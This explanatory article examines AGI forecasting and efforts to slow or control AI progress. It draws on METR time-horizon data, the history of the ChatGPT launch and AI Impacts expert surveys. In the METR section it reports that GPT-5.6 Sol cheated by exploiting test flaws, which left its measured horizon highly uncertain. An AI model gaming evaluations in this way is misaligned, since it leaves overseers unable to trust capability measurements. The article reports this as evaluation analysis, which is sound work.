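# Can the arrival of artificial general intelligence be controlled or slowed, and why have forecasts of AI breakthroughs failed?

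## What it means to forecast AGI and to slow it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on techniques that may lead to it, and researchers have tried to predict its arrival since the field began. Experts have often misjudged when a capability would come and how much it would matter, as they did with ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022. Governments, companies and campaigners have also tried, or proposed, to control how fast the work goes. The two efforts are connected because a law or treaty can take years to prepare, and the people preparing it need some idea of how long they have.

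### Definitions of AGI

Researchers do not agree on what AGI means. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to settle claims about AGI, cites a survey from two decades ago that collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. The paper also describes a 2023 dispute over a research team's report of "sparks" of general intelligence in one of the most capable models of its time. Critics and defenders largely agreed on what the model could do but disagreed on whether it counted as general intelligence.

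Forecasts of when AGI will arrive can shift by decades depending on how the question is worded. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers about two milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor is the point at which machines could do the same for every occupation. The median answers were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation. The dates should arguably be much closer, because an occupation is little more than a bundle of tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, cites the gap as evidence of how sensitive such dates are to definition.

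Under a looser definition, AGI may already have arrived. OpenAI's charter describes it as systems that do most economically valuable work, without specifying which work or how much of it. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's Greg Brockman said that AGI was here, according to Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, had already suggested that some current models amount to a kind of AGI, because the company's model Claude codes about as well as its top engineers (*Pathways to AGI*, 2026). Two months after the Astra launch, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six leading models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. Brockman and Hong may well agree about what the models can do but apply different standards. Companies that sell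 models also write many of the definitions of AGI, which is a reason to check any announcement or forecast against the wording its author used.

### Capability, release and use

Even with a fixed definition of AGI, there are several possible dates for its arrival. A model can have a capability for months before anyone outside the company that trained it can use it, and many more years may pass before enough people use it to affect wages or output. Computer scientists usually forecast when the capability will first exist, while economists forecast when it will affect the economy. Sarma and colleagues point out that a researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who expects no major effect on labor until 2045 could both be right.

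A company decides whether and when to release a model. In its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, OpenAI offered the model first to a limited set of organizations and promised it to paying subscribers over the following days, but it could have waited longer or not released the model at all. Widespread use then depends on how quickly other people and organizations adopt the model. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide productivity gains, but software spreads much faster than wiring, so AI may not take as long. The distinction between release and use also matters for control, because a rule that takes effect at release doesn't restrict a model that a company is already using for its own research.

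### Scoring a forecast

Forecasters are usually judged by their Brier score. For each question, this is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A person's overall score is the average across all the questions they answered, and lower is better. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance scores (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 if it happens and 0.01 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

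A single score of 0.81 is weak evidence that a forecaster failed. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to each of ten events and one of them happens. The average score is (0.81 + 9 × 0.01) / 10 = 0.09, and one event in ten is what 10% estimates should produce. Showing failure takes a run of surprises, preferably in the same direction. Forecasts of AGI itself provide no such run, and Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The evidence has to come from narrower questions that already have answers, such as how well models would score on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for comparing models).

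### The time horizon

Much of the current argument about when AGI will arrive relies on one measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR gives each model a large set of tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each task takes a human expert, mostly by paying skilled people to do it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the staff then fit a logistic curve for each model that predicts its chance of success from the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

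The figure measures how hard the work is, though people often misread it as the time a model can work alone. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than a person would. The figure also depends heavily on the success rate required. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours for 50% success and only about 70 minutes for 80%.

Across successive models the horizon has grown roughly exponentially:

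H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d)

Here H0 is the horizon at the start, t is the time elapsed and d is the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, at 320 minutes. It gives a doubling time of about 196 days from 2019 to 2025, but 131 days for models since 2023. The forecast for one year ahead is 320 × 2^(365/196) minutes, or about 19 hours, with the first doubling time and 320 × 2^(365/131) minutes, or about 37 hours, with the second. The forecast therefore nearly doubles depending on which years one thinks are representative.

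Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, faced that choice in January 2026 when predicting how long a task AI could complete by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours. Cotra guessed 24 in case the faster trend was real, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recounts that METR's estimate for a model released in February was already about 12 hours, and that by March the forecast for December had risen to more than 100. METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks of about a work week, and that length was doubling every 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. A work week, or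 about 40 hours, is at the top of Cotra's January range and far below the March forecast, but the comparison is loose because METR had added longer and more open-ended tasks in between.

The slope of METR's time horizon trend seems more reliable than its individual points. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Cheating makes the longest horizons even less certain. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited flaws in the tests so often that its horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither number robust. The growth is also hard to read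 as steady progress, because Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, shows that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps.

The larger doubt is that most of METR's original tasks are self-contained and can be marked by a computer, unlike most jobs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in the November update METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated horizons at 80% success with data on real work inside two companies and found the extrapolations 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. The curve is good evidence about checkable software work, but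 a forecaster who uses it to date AGI has to add an assumption about all other work.

### Compute and recursive self-improvement

Compute is the computing power used to train, run or experiment with AI. Researchers often count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Forecasters like it because chip production and spending are visible in advance. On its own, it understates progress, because researchers also find ways to get more from each operation. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, therefore treats capability as "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. A company that quadruples its training compute while its algorithms become three times as efficient has twelve times the effective compute. Physical compute is comparatively easy for outsiders to count, which makes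 it a natural target for measures such as United States export controls on AI chips.

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build better AI models, which may then speed up the next round. Weak forms have existed for some time, as models write code and generate training data for their successors. Forecasters worry about a model that could do all or nearly all of the research. Better models would supply more research labor, but new ideas get harder to find once the easy ones are used up, and testing them takes compute that extra labor does not provide. Whether progress would keep accelerating depends on whether the added labor outweighs these constraints.

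METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on high-level access to the company, concluded that the capabilities of Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, probably mostly because AI was doing AI research. The range is wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

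If the figure is right, researchers' productivity must have risen much more than twofold. Cotra reasons that algorithms are only one input to capability, so they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Labor is in turn only one input to better algorithms. If experiments matter about as much, effective labor must rise by the square of the algorithmic speed-up, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to roughly ten times because ideas have become harder to find since the speed-up began. The model is very simple and Cotra calls the result very uncertain, though Anthropic staff informally report a similar figure. This means that d in the formula above may not be constant. A forecast based on past doubling times will put AGI too late if the loop strengthens, and too early if compute or ideas run short.

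### Stopping, delaying and steering

People who talk about controlling the arrival of AGI may want to stop it, delay it or steer it. Stopping it means preventing anyone from building it, permanently or until some condition is met. Delaying it means making it arrive later. One way is a pause, which halts work on the most capable models for a time. Another is pacing, which slows their rate of improvement. A third is a waiting period, which sets a fixed gap between finishing a model and using it to develop the next. Steering it means accepting that AGI will come, perhaps on the same date, and trying to change who builds it, what it can do or which safeguards surround it.

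The main ways to slow AGI are chip restrictions, laws, company policies and treaties, which differ in whom they bind and how long they take. A government that restricts chip sales slows the buyers it cuts off but not its own companies, so the restriction may delay AGI in one country but otherwise only influence who builds it first. A law applies to the companies within its jurisdiction. A company can change its own policy in a day and reverse the change just as quickly. A treaty could bind rival states, but they would first have to negotiate it and find a way to verify compliance.

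Delay is hard to prove because it is the difference between the date something happened and the date it would otherwise have happened, and nobody can observe the second date. If a pause delays AGI by six months while forecasts disagree by decades, nobody will be able to detect the delay from the arrival date. Sarma and colleagues therefore want forecasters to answer conditional questions about how the expected date changes under different policies, instead of giving a bare probability.

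### The Collingridge dilemma and the problem of lead time

The difficulty predates modern AI, and Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, called it the "dilemma of control". A technology is easy to change early on, but nobody yet knows its effects. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is so embedded in the economy and in people's habits that changing it is slow and expensive. Competition, scale and long lead times also make it harder to change. Collingridge advised decision-makers to assume ignorance rather than count on better prediction, and to prefer choices that they could later recognise as mistakes and reverse.

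That advice is appealing when forecasts are as bad as they have been for AI, and the RAND review gives similar advice. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners agree in advance on observable triggers, such as a model completing software projects of several weeks on its own, and revise their assumptions when one occurs. But flexibility helps only if people can act faster than the technology changes, and a trigger may leave them little time. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, they would go from one-week tasks to two-week tasks in that time. A government that then began a 24-month legislative process would see between six and seven further doublings before it finished, roughly a hundredfold increase, if the trend held that long.

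Suppose a rule takes 24 months to prepare and experts expect the capability it governs in 60 months. Officials could reasonably wait three years before starting. If the capability instead arrives in 18 months and they start that day, the rule takes effect in month 42, two years late. Had they started at once, despite the forecast, the rule would still have been six months late. The opposite error also has a downside. If experts say 18 months and the capability takes 60, officials who rush will have a rule in force three years early, written when they knew least about the capability. In the first example, a six-month delay in the capability would have given officials who started at once just enough time. Officials who started only when the capability arrived would still have been two years late, because the delay would have postponed their start by the same six months.

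## The release of ChatGPT in November 2022

On November 30, 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free "research preview", a trial version meant partly to collect feedback. Its builders knew far more about it than any outside forecaster, but its popularity surprised them too. *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), published in MIT Technology Review, draws on interviews with four of them. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, had expected ChatGPT to gain a following but not to become mainstream. Liam Fedus, a scientist on the project, knew that many general-purpose chatbots had failed and thought the odds were poor. Three months after the release, Jan Leike, who led the team working on making models do what users want, still could not explain why it had spread so fast.

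The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) describes an internal poll in which most of the OpenAI staff who took part predicted 10,000 to 50,000 users. When someone suggested a million, colleagues called it wildly optimistic. The Atlantic, quoted in Willison (2023), describes a betting pool on the number of users in the first week, in which the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT reached a million users in five days, at least 20 times what most people in the poll had predicted.

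The low guesses had some basis. OpenAI had shown a chatbot at a Microsoft conference earlier that year and attracted almost no interest. The team then gave a prototype to about 50 friends and relatives, and Fedus recalls that roughly 10% used it every day. Two of them, both company founders, talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day. The team later took this as a sign that the product would last. But the test measured only how many people kept using the chatbot, so it could not show how large the audience would be, which also depends on how many people hear about a product and how many of them try it.

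### How OpenAI decided

ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, a 2021 project in which a model searched the internet and wrote answers. The team gave a newer model, GPT-3.5, a similar conversational interface and debated whether to turn it into a narrower tool for meetings, writing or coding. OpenAI also had a good reason to wait, because it was already developing the more capable GPT-4. Fedus and another researcher, Christina Kim, told The Verge that Schulman cast the deciding vote for an early release, with the support of the chief executive, Sam Altman. Schulman decided about two weeks before the launch. The team cancelled its Thanksgiving plans and spent much of the time trying to make the model misbehave so that they could fix the problems they found.

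Forbes, quoted in Willison (2025), gave a more complicated account. Altman and colleagues had shelved the chatbot that autumn in favor of tools for particular fields. They revived it in November, after those tools failed to catch on inside the company and image generators such as Stable Diffusion had drawn attention to AI. The New York Times reported a third reason, fear that a competitor would release something first. Willison takes this to be the main reason in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, but all three could be true. If Forbes is right, even an outsider who had seen OpenAI's plans in October would probably have predicted no chatbot release that year.

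OpenAI based its safety review on a comparison with earlier models. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at the company, told Heaven that the team did not consider ChatGPT a completely new risk, because GPT-3.5 was already in use and produced the same kinds of unwanted output. This was a reasonable judgment about the model, but it did not account for how many people would use it. After the launch, Agarwal said that ChatGPT's popularity had made known problems critical. A rule that required outside review only after a jump in capability would also have missed ChatGPT, because it would not have depended on the number of users.

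### Counting the users

According to Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023), the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly active users in January 2023 and called it the fastest-growing consumer application in history. TikTok had taken nine months to reach that number, and Instagram two and a half years.

UBS based this number on data from Similarweb, not OpenAI. Similarweb estimates website traffic partly by extrapolating from people who use certain browser extensions. Wodecki (2023), in *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says*, reports 123 million unique visitors in a month, 116% more than the month before, and an average of about 13 million a day. The increase implies about 57 million visitors in December. The number of visitors may be higher than the number of users, because someone with a phone and a laptop may be counted twice,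 and someone who found the site overloaded may be counted without having sent a message.

The New York Times, citing two people with knowledge of the company's numbers, gave a much lower figure of more than 30 million users, with about five million visits a day, two months after launch. Willison considers this more reliable than the Similarweb estimate. *ChatGPT Tops 25 Million Daily Visits*, Carr's post on Similarweb's site, gives about 25 million visits a day for the week around the end of January, five times the Times figure. Different definitions and dates may explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. Whether ChatGPT set a record for growth depends on which figure is right, but OpenAI's predictions failed either way, since even 30 million users is 600 times the top of the range that most staff had given.

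OpenAI now publishes weekly figures for active users, which *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) defines as people who sent a message in the previous seven days, a stricter test than visiting the site. The Verge reported 300 million weekly users in late 2024, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives 1.2 billion for September 2026. By early December the total was above 1.2 billion, with more than 100 million people paying, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. These totals may include duplicates, because OpenAI acknowledges that one person with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*.

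OpenAI's later forecasts were too high. It had hoped to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 but got there about seven months late, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). This error was much smaller than the one in 2022, and by then the company had three years of growth to extrapolate from.

### What was new and what was not

The technology behind ChatGPT already existed. GPT-3 had appeared in 2020, and OpenAI had finished training the GPT-3.5 model behind ChatGPT in early 2022. In January 2022 it released InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions. Developers could use these models through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Leike told Heaven that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year before ChatGPT came out. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts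 ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* reported that two days before the launch, OpenAI gave developers text-davinci-003, a closely related model also trained on human feedback. That model caused far less excitement than ChatGPT.

OpenAI changed the last stage of training, which used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model trained only on text learns to continue a passage, so it may respond to a question with more questions. To make the model answer, OpenAI first had people write example conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and trained it to imitate these conversations. Trainers then talked to the chatbot. According to its launch post, OpenAI picked messages from these chats at random, generated several alternatives to each and had the trainers rank them.

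The rankings served to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives each response a score. In the InstructGPT work, which ChatGPT's training closely followed, the scores relate to people's choices by this formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rA − rB))

Here rA and rB are the scores of two responses to the same prompt. If A scores two points higher than B, the formula predicts that a person will prefer A about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the rankings. OpenAI then used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization to adjust the chatbot in small steps so that its responses scored higher, and repeated the process several times.

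InstructGPT had already gone through most of this process. Fedus said that for ChatGPT the team added some conversational data, which helped a lot, and tuned the process a bit. ChatGPT could ask a follow-up question when a request was unclear, and users could correct it instead of starting again. It was also free to anyone with a browser, while the API was built for programmers. Schulman told Heaven that standard benchmarks showed little difference in raw ability between ChatGPT and its predecessors.

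The benchmark forecasts and researcher surveys made before the launch mainly covered when machines would be able to do particular tasks, not when a company would offer such a machine to the public for free or how many people would want it. A forecaster could therefore have predicted the capabilities of language models in 2022 perfectly and still not have anticipated ChatGPT's release or its popularity. The benchmarks also gave little weight to convenience, which seems to have mattered more to the public than slightly higher test scores.

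### The companies that held back

Google announced LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, in May 2021, but by the time ChatGPT appeared, it had let only a limited number of people try the model, in restricted demonstrations. LaMDA was probably not a finished equivalent of ChatGPT. Schulman has said that Google's chatbots were more specialized, often taking on a persona, and that people used them for fun rather than for work such as rewriting code, according to TwinMind's summary of a podcast interview, *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*. Google's executives also thought they had more to lose than a start-up. In December 2022 they told employees that a chatbot's mistakes would do more harm to Google's reputation, CNBC reported.

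In September 2022, researchers at DeepMind, Google's sister company, wrote that the rules for their chatbot, Sparrow, needed "substantial expansion and refinement before real-world usage". *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT*, an overview on the site LifeArchitect.ai, pairs this with a statement OpenAI made that December. OpenAI also said that its chatbot was not yet reliable enough for anything important, but that it believed in "shipping early & often" and learning from use.

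On November 15, 2022, Meta released a demo of Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers, and withdrew it three days later after users showed it producing convincing but false research. The episode added to the worries of the OpenAI team, which was preparing to launch ChatGPT. ChatGPT also invented facts, but OpenAI presented it as an early demo for general conversation, while Meta had promoted Galactica as a tool for scientists, who care a great deal about invented citations. Anyone predicting ChatGPT's reception from Galactica, the most recent comparable launch, would have expected OpenAI to withdraw it quickly.

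Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021, showed the most restraint. It trained a first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. In March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's launch, it opened Claude to customers. The company said that it had held Claude back to avoid speeding up progress in AI capabilities, and that it was now deploying Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

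A single company's restraint has limited force because the public gets the technology as soon as any company releases it. If T1, T2 and so on up to Tn are the dates on which n companies would release comparable models, the first release comes at

T = min(T1, T2, …, Tn)

Any company can bring T forward on its own, but a company that waits can delay T only if it would otherwise have been first, and only until the next company is ready to release. If Anthropic would otherwise have released Claude in July 2022, and Claude would have had the same effect as ChatGPT, Anthropic's restraint delayed the boom by a little over four months. The delay had some value, and Anthropic got some research done in that time. But it also gave up the chance to be first, and OpenAI's success showed its competitors how much being first could be worth.

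### The reaction at Google, Microsoft and among legislators

Google had kept LaMDA from the public for 18 months before ChatGPT's release, but its caution ended soon afterward. Its management treated ChatGPT as a "code red" threat, and in February 2023 the company announced Bard, a chatbot that ran on a smaller version of LaMDA. An advertisement for Bard contained a false claim about a space telescope, and the market value of Google's parent company fell by about $100 billion in a day. Google had been right about the risk to its reputation, but it still opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain in March, within four months of ChatGPT's release.

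Microsoft had a head start because it was already OpenAI's main backer. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that used an OpenAI model, had impressed its chief executive, Satya Nadella. According to *Supremacy*, Parmy Olson's history of the race between AI companies, Nadella pressed product groups to use OpenAI's models and berated managers in Microsoft's research division for achieving less than OpenAI's much smaller staff. After ChatGPT's launch, Microsoft agreed to invest more in OpenAI, an investment that Heaven (2023), in *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from*, puts at $10 billion. It also began building the technology into its Office software and added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. Halpern (2023), in *The Year A.I. Ate the Internet*, lists these releases alongside Meta's LLaMA, a family of language models. ChatGPT thus sped up the whole industry, although it was only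 a slight technical advance.

Legislators moved much more slowly. The European Commission had proposed its AI Act in April 2021, but its rules depended mainly on what a system was for, so they were poorly suited to a chatbot with no single purpose. In June 2023 the European Parliament backed duties for the developers of general-purpose models, and a revised version took effect in August 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT's launch. In the United States, a Senate subcommittee questioned Altman in May 2023, after thousands of people had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause. He suggested that the government license the most capable models, but Congress did not create a licensing system that year.

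Regulators who could use existing law acted sooner. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy information and an age check. The authority could act within four months of ChatGPT's release because Europe had settled its data protection rules years earlier. But those rules gave it power only over personal data, and the order had no evident effect on the pace of AI development.

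### Whether anyone could have forecast it

One view is that nobody outside OpenAI could have predicted the release date, because it depended on a business decision. The history supports this, since a handful of people chose the date about two weeks in advance, perhaps after shelving the project, and might easily have waited for GPT-4. Better data on chips or benchmarks would not have helped anyone predict what Schulman and the others would decide.

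On the other view, some such release was bound to come soon. By mid-2022 OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic all had models that could hold a conversation. Suppose, for illustration, that each had a 5% chance of releasing a good free chatbot in any given month, independently of the others. The chance that at least one would do so is then 1 − 0.95^4, or about 19%, in a given month and 1 − 0.95^48, or about 91%, over a year. A forecaster could be nearly sure that a release would come within a year but have little idea which month.

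The two views are therefore compatible and differ mostly in how precise they require a forecast to be. If OpenAI had waited for GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, the public would have had its chatbot about three and a half months later. An error of that size is trivial in a forecast of AGI that spans decades, but it matters to an official who learns of a launch on the day it happens. The second view also benefits from hindsight. Someone who saw LaMDA in May 2021 and predicted a public release within a year would have been wrong, and the 5% in the example is a guess that nobody could have checked at the time.

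The public response to ChatGPT was harder to foresee than its release. Meta had put another free chatbot, BlenderBot 3, online for Americans in August 2022, and it drew much less attention. A forecaster who had correctly predicted that a company would release a chatbot that August would still have had little reason to expect ChatGPT to set off a race among the largest technology companies.

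## Surveys of AI researchers and the mathematics results of 2026

ChatGPT also surprised AI researchers outside OpenAI. In the summer of 2022, a research group called AI Impacts asked 738 researchers when machines would be able to do various tasks. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, a review of the surveys for the magazine Asterisk, Alexander counts five of these tasks that ChatGPT could do when it came out less than four months later. The researchers' median forecasts for those five had ranged from four to ten years.

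AI Impacts has run four of these surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and has kept nearly all the questions the same. Readers can therefore see how researchers' expectations changed and check the early answers against what happened.

### Who answered the surveys

AI Impacts sent its first two surveys to people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. In 2023 it widened the pool to six conferences and journals, reached 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 responses. The fourth survey, in December 2024, had more than 1,000 respondents, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

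The response rate fell from 21% in 2016 to 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. A low rate is a problem only if the people who answered think differently from those who didn't. Katja Grace, who led all four surveys, defends the rate in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the grounds that surveys sent to more than 20,000 people tend to get about 10%, and that another large survey of AI researchers got 4%. AI Impacts paid respondents, sent many reminders and kept the invitation vague, so that people with strong views on AI risk would not be especially drawn to it.

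The group also compared respondents with non-respondents. Researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia were less likely than others to answer, and those who did answer expected HLMI sooner. A representative sample would therefore probably have given a slightly earlier date. A larger limitation is that doing AI research is a different skill from forecasting it, as Grace and her coauthors acknowledge.

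### From thousands of answers to one date

The surveys ask when a task will be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues explain in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* how they turn the answers into a single forecast. Half of the respondents give the years by which they think a milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The other half give the chance that it will happen within a set number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. Either way, each person supplies three pairs of a year and a probability.

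The researchers then fit a gamma distribution to each person's three points. This is a curve that starts at zero in the present and has a long tail, so it can represent someone who thinks a milestone will probably come in 20 years but might take 100. Finally, they average the curves:

F(t) = (F1(t) + F2(t) + … + Fn(t)) / n

Here Fi(t) is the probability person i gives that the milestone will arrive by year t. The headline date is the year in which the average, F(t), reaches 50%. If three people give HLMI a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of arriving by 2047, the average is 50% and the headline date is 2047, although only one of them gave it a 50% chance by then. The average also hides disagreement about earlier dates. In the 2023 survey, the average chance of HLMI by 2027 was 10%, which could mean that everyone thought it unlikely or that a tenth of the respondents were sure of it. The individual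 curves varied widely.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for HLMI barely changed in the six years to 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year. The most likely cause is the new models, starting with ChatGPT, that appeared between the two surveys. The larger pool of respondents does not explain the change, because researchers from the four added venues gave much the same answers as those from the original two.

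But the forecasts for individual tasks changed much less. Grace and colleagues asked about 32 of the same tasks in both years, and the expected dates came forward by an average of one year, though the dates for eleven tasks moved later. HLMI covers far more than those 32 tasks, so the two shifts need not match, but the difference suggests that researchers are unsure of their long-range dates. Sarma and colleagues find it more reassuring that prediction markets and forecasting models based on compute have moved in the same direction. This agreement gives some support to the direction of the change, though the same new AI models influenced all three methods.

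### How wording changes the date

In every survey with published dates for both, respondents expected full automation of labor between 69 and 104 years after HLMI, even though occupations are made up of tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they point to two differences in how they asked. Before the question on full automation, respondents had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. This may have led them to think about the hardest cases. Respondents to the HLMI question did not answer these questions first, and only they were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

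Respondents' forecasts for the same milestone differ depending on whether they are asked for a year or a probability. In 2023, those asked for the year by which HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving put it 17 years away, in 2040. Those asked for probabilities by fixed years gave answers that implied 34 years, or 2057. The published forecast of 2047 combines the two. Similarly, in the 2016 survey, respondents asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving said within 40 years, while those asked for its chance of arriving within 40 years said 30%.

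Comparisons between surveys by different groups are even less reliable. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom report the answers that 170 experts gave in 2012 and 2013. Their median date for HLMI was 2040, about two decades earlier than the 2061 in AI Impacts' first survey. The gap doesn't show that experts lost confidence between the surveys, because Müller and Bostrom defined HLMI as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, a much lower bar than AI Impacts' "every task". They also recruited many of their respondents at conferences on AGI and the philosophy of AI.

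These effects are larger than most of the changes that make news. A shift between two surveys with the same wording is still meaningful, but a date such as 2047 gives a planner very little to work with. AI Impacts advises in the FAQ that the forecasts be treated as rough estimates.

### Scoring the early answers

The 2016 survey gives little support to the common criticism that AI researchers underestimate progress. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, checked its 32 narrow tasks six and a half years later. The survey counted a task as feasible if a lab could do it within a year, so Levermore compared what AI had publicly achieved by February 2023 with what the experts had expected to be feasible five and a half years after the survey. Their probabilities implied that about nine of the tasks would have been done. Levermore judged that ten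 had been, with a plausible range of 7 to 15.

The average Brier score was 0.19, better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Levermore then recalculated the score as if the experts had expected progress to be 1.5 times slower or 1.5 times faster. Either change worsened the score, to 0.26 or 0.27, so the experts had the overall pace about right.

The experts were less good at predicting which tasks AI would achieve. Someone who knew only that it would achieve ten of the 32 could have given each a 31% chance and scored 0.31 × 0.69, or about 0.21. The experts did only slightly better. According to Levermore, AI had progressed faster than they expected in writing and coding and more slowly in games and robotics.

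Alexander, using slightly different judgments, also concluded that the 2016 experts got the pace "just right". Six milestones came earlier than the experts' median dates and six came later, and only one fell outside their 90% range. AI wrote a good high school history essay in 2023, the year they had expected.

The 2022 respondents did much worse. By Alexander's review the following year, nine milestones had been met, all before the median predicted date. The respondents had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of being met that early. Three had been met before the survey began. For example, a poker program had beaten top professionals in 2019, but the median respondent expected AI to be able to win the World Series of Poker in 2027.

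The forecasts were not as bad as this record suggests. The earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so the only errors that could have appeared by 2023 were milestones met earlier than predicted. The three old milestones may have confused respondents, who might reasonably have assumed that a survey would not ask about something AI could already do. ChatGPT met five of the other six on its own. These five are closer to one large surprise than to five separate ones, because a researcher who underestimated language models would have got them all wrong. The forecasts were still poor, because the respondents worked in the field and GPT-3 had been available for two years, yet they put these tasks about as far away as any other hard problem.

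Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a distance that sounded reasonable instead of working out a date. An old joke, known as Platt's law, is that forecasts always put transformative AI about 30 years away. Similarly, someone who always gives six years for a task that seems "hard but possible" will answer 2022 in 2016 and 2028 in 2022. If AI first manages the task in 2023, the first answer is off by one year and the second by five, although the same habit produced both. Between the two surveys, the forecast date for the median task moved by three years, halfway between no change, as expected from forecasters with a fixed date in mind, and the six years expected from those who followed the habit strictly.

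This explanation fits the forecasts for near-term tasks better than those for HLMI, which went from 45 years away in 2016 to 38 in 2022, almost exactly as they would if the predicted date had stayed fixed. But if the explanation is even partly right, luck contributed to the good score in 2016, and that score doesn't prove that the same community can predict when AGI will arrive.

### Forecasts of AI in mathematics

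The researchers' forecasts failed most obviously in mathematics. In 2016 they expected that in 2051 AI would match the best competitors in the Putnam, a very hard contest for undergraduates, and that in 2066 it would prove new theorems worthy of top mathematics journals. By 2022 they had cut these dates to 2027 and 2037, the two largest changes in the survey. But AI was proving such theorems by 2026, at least 11 years ahead of the 2022 forecast.

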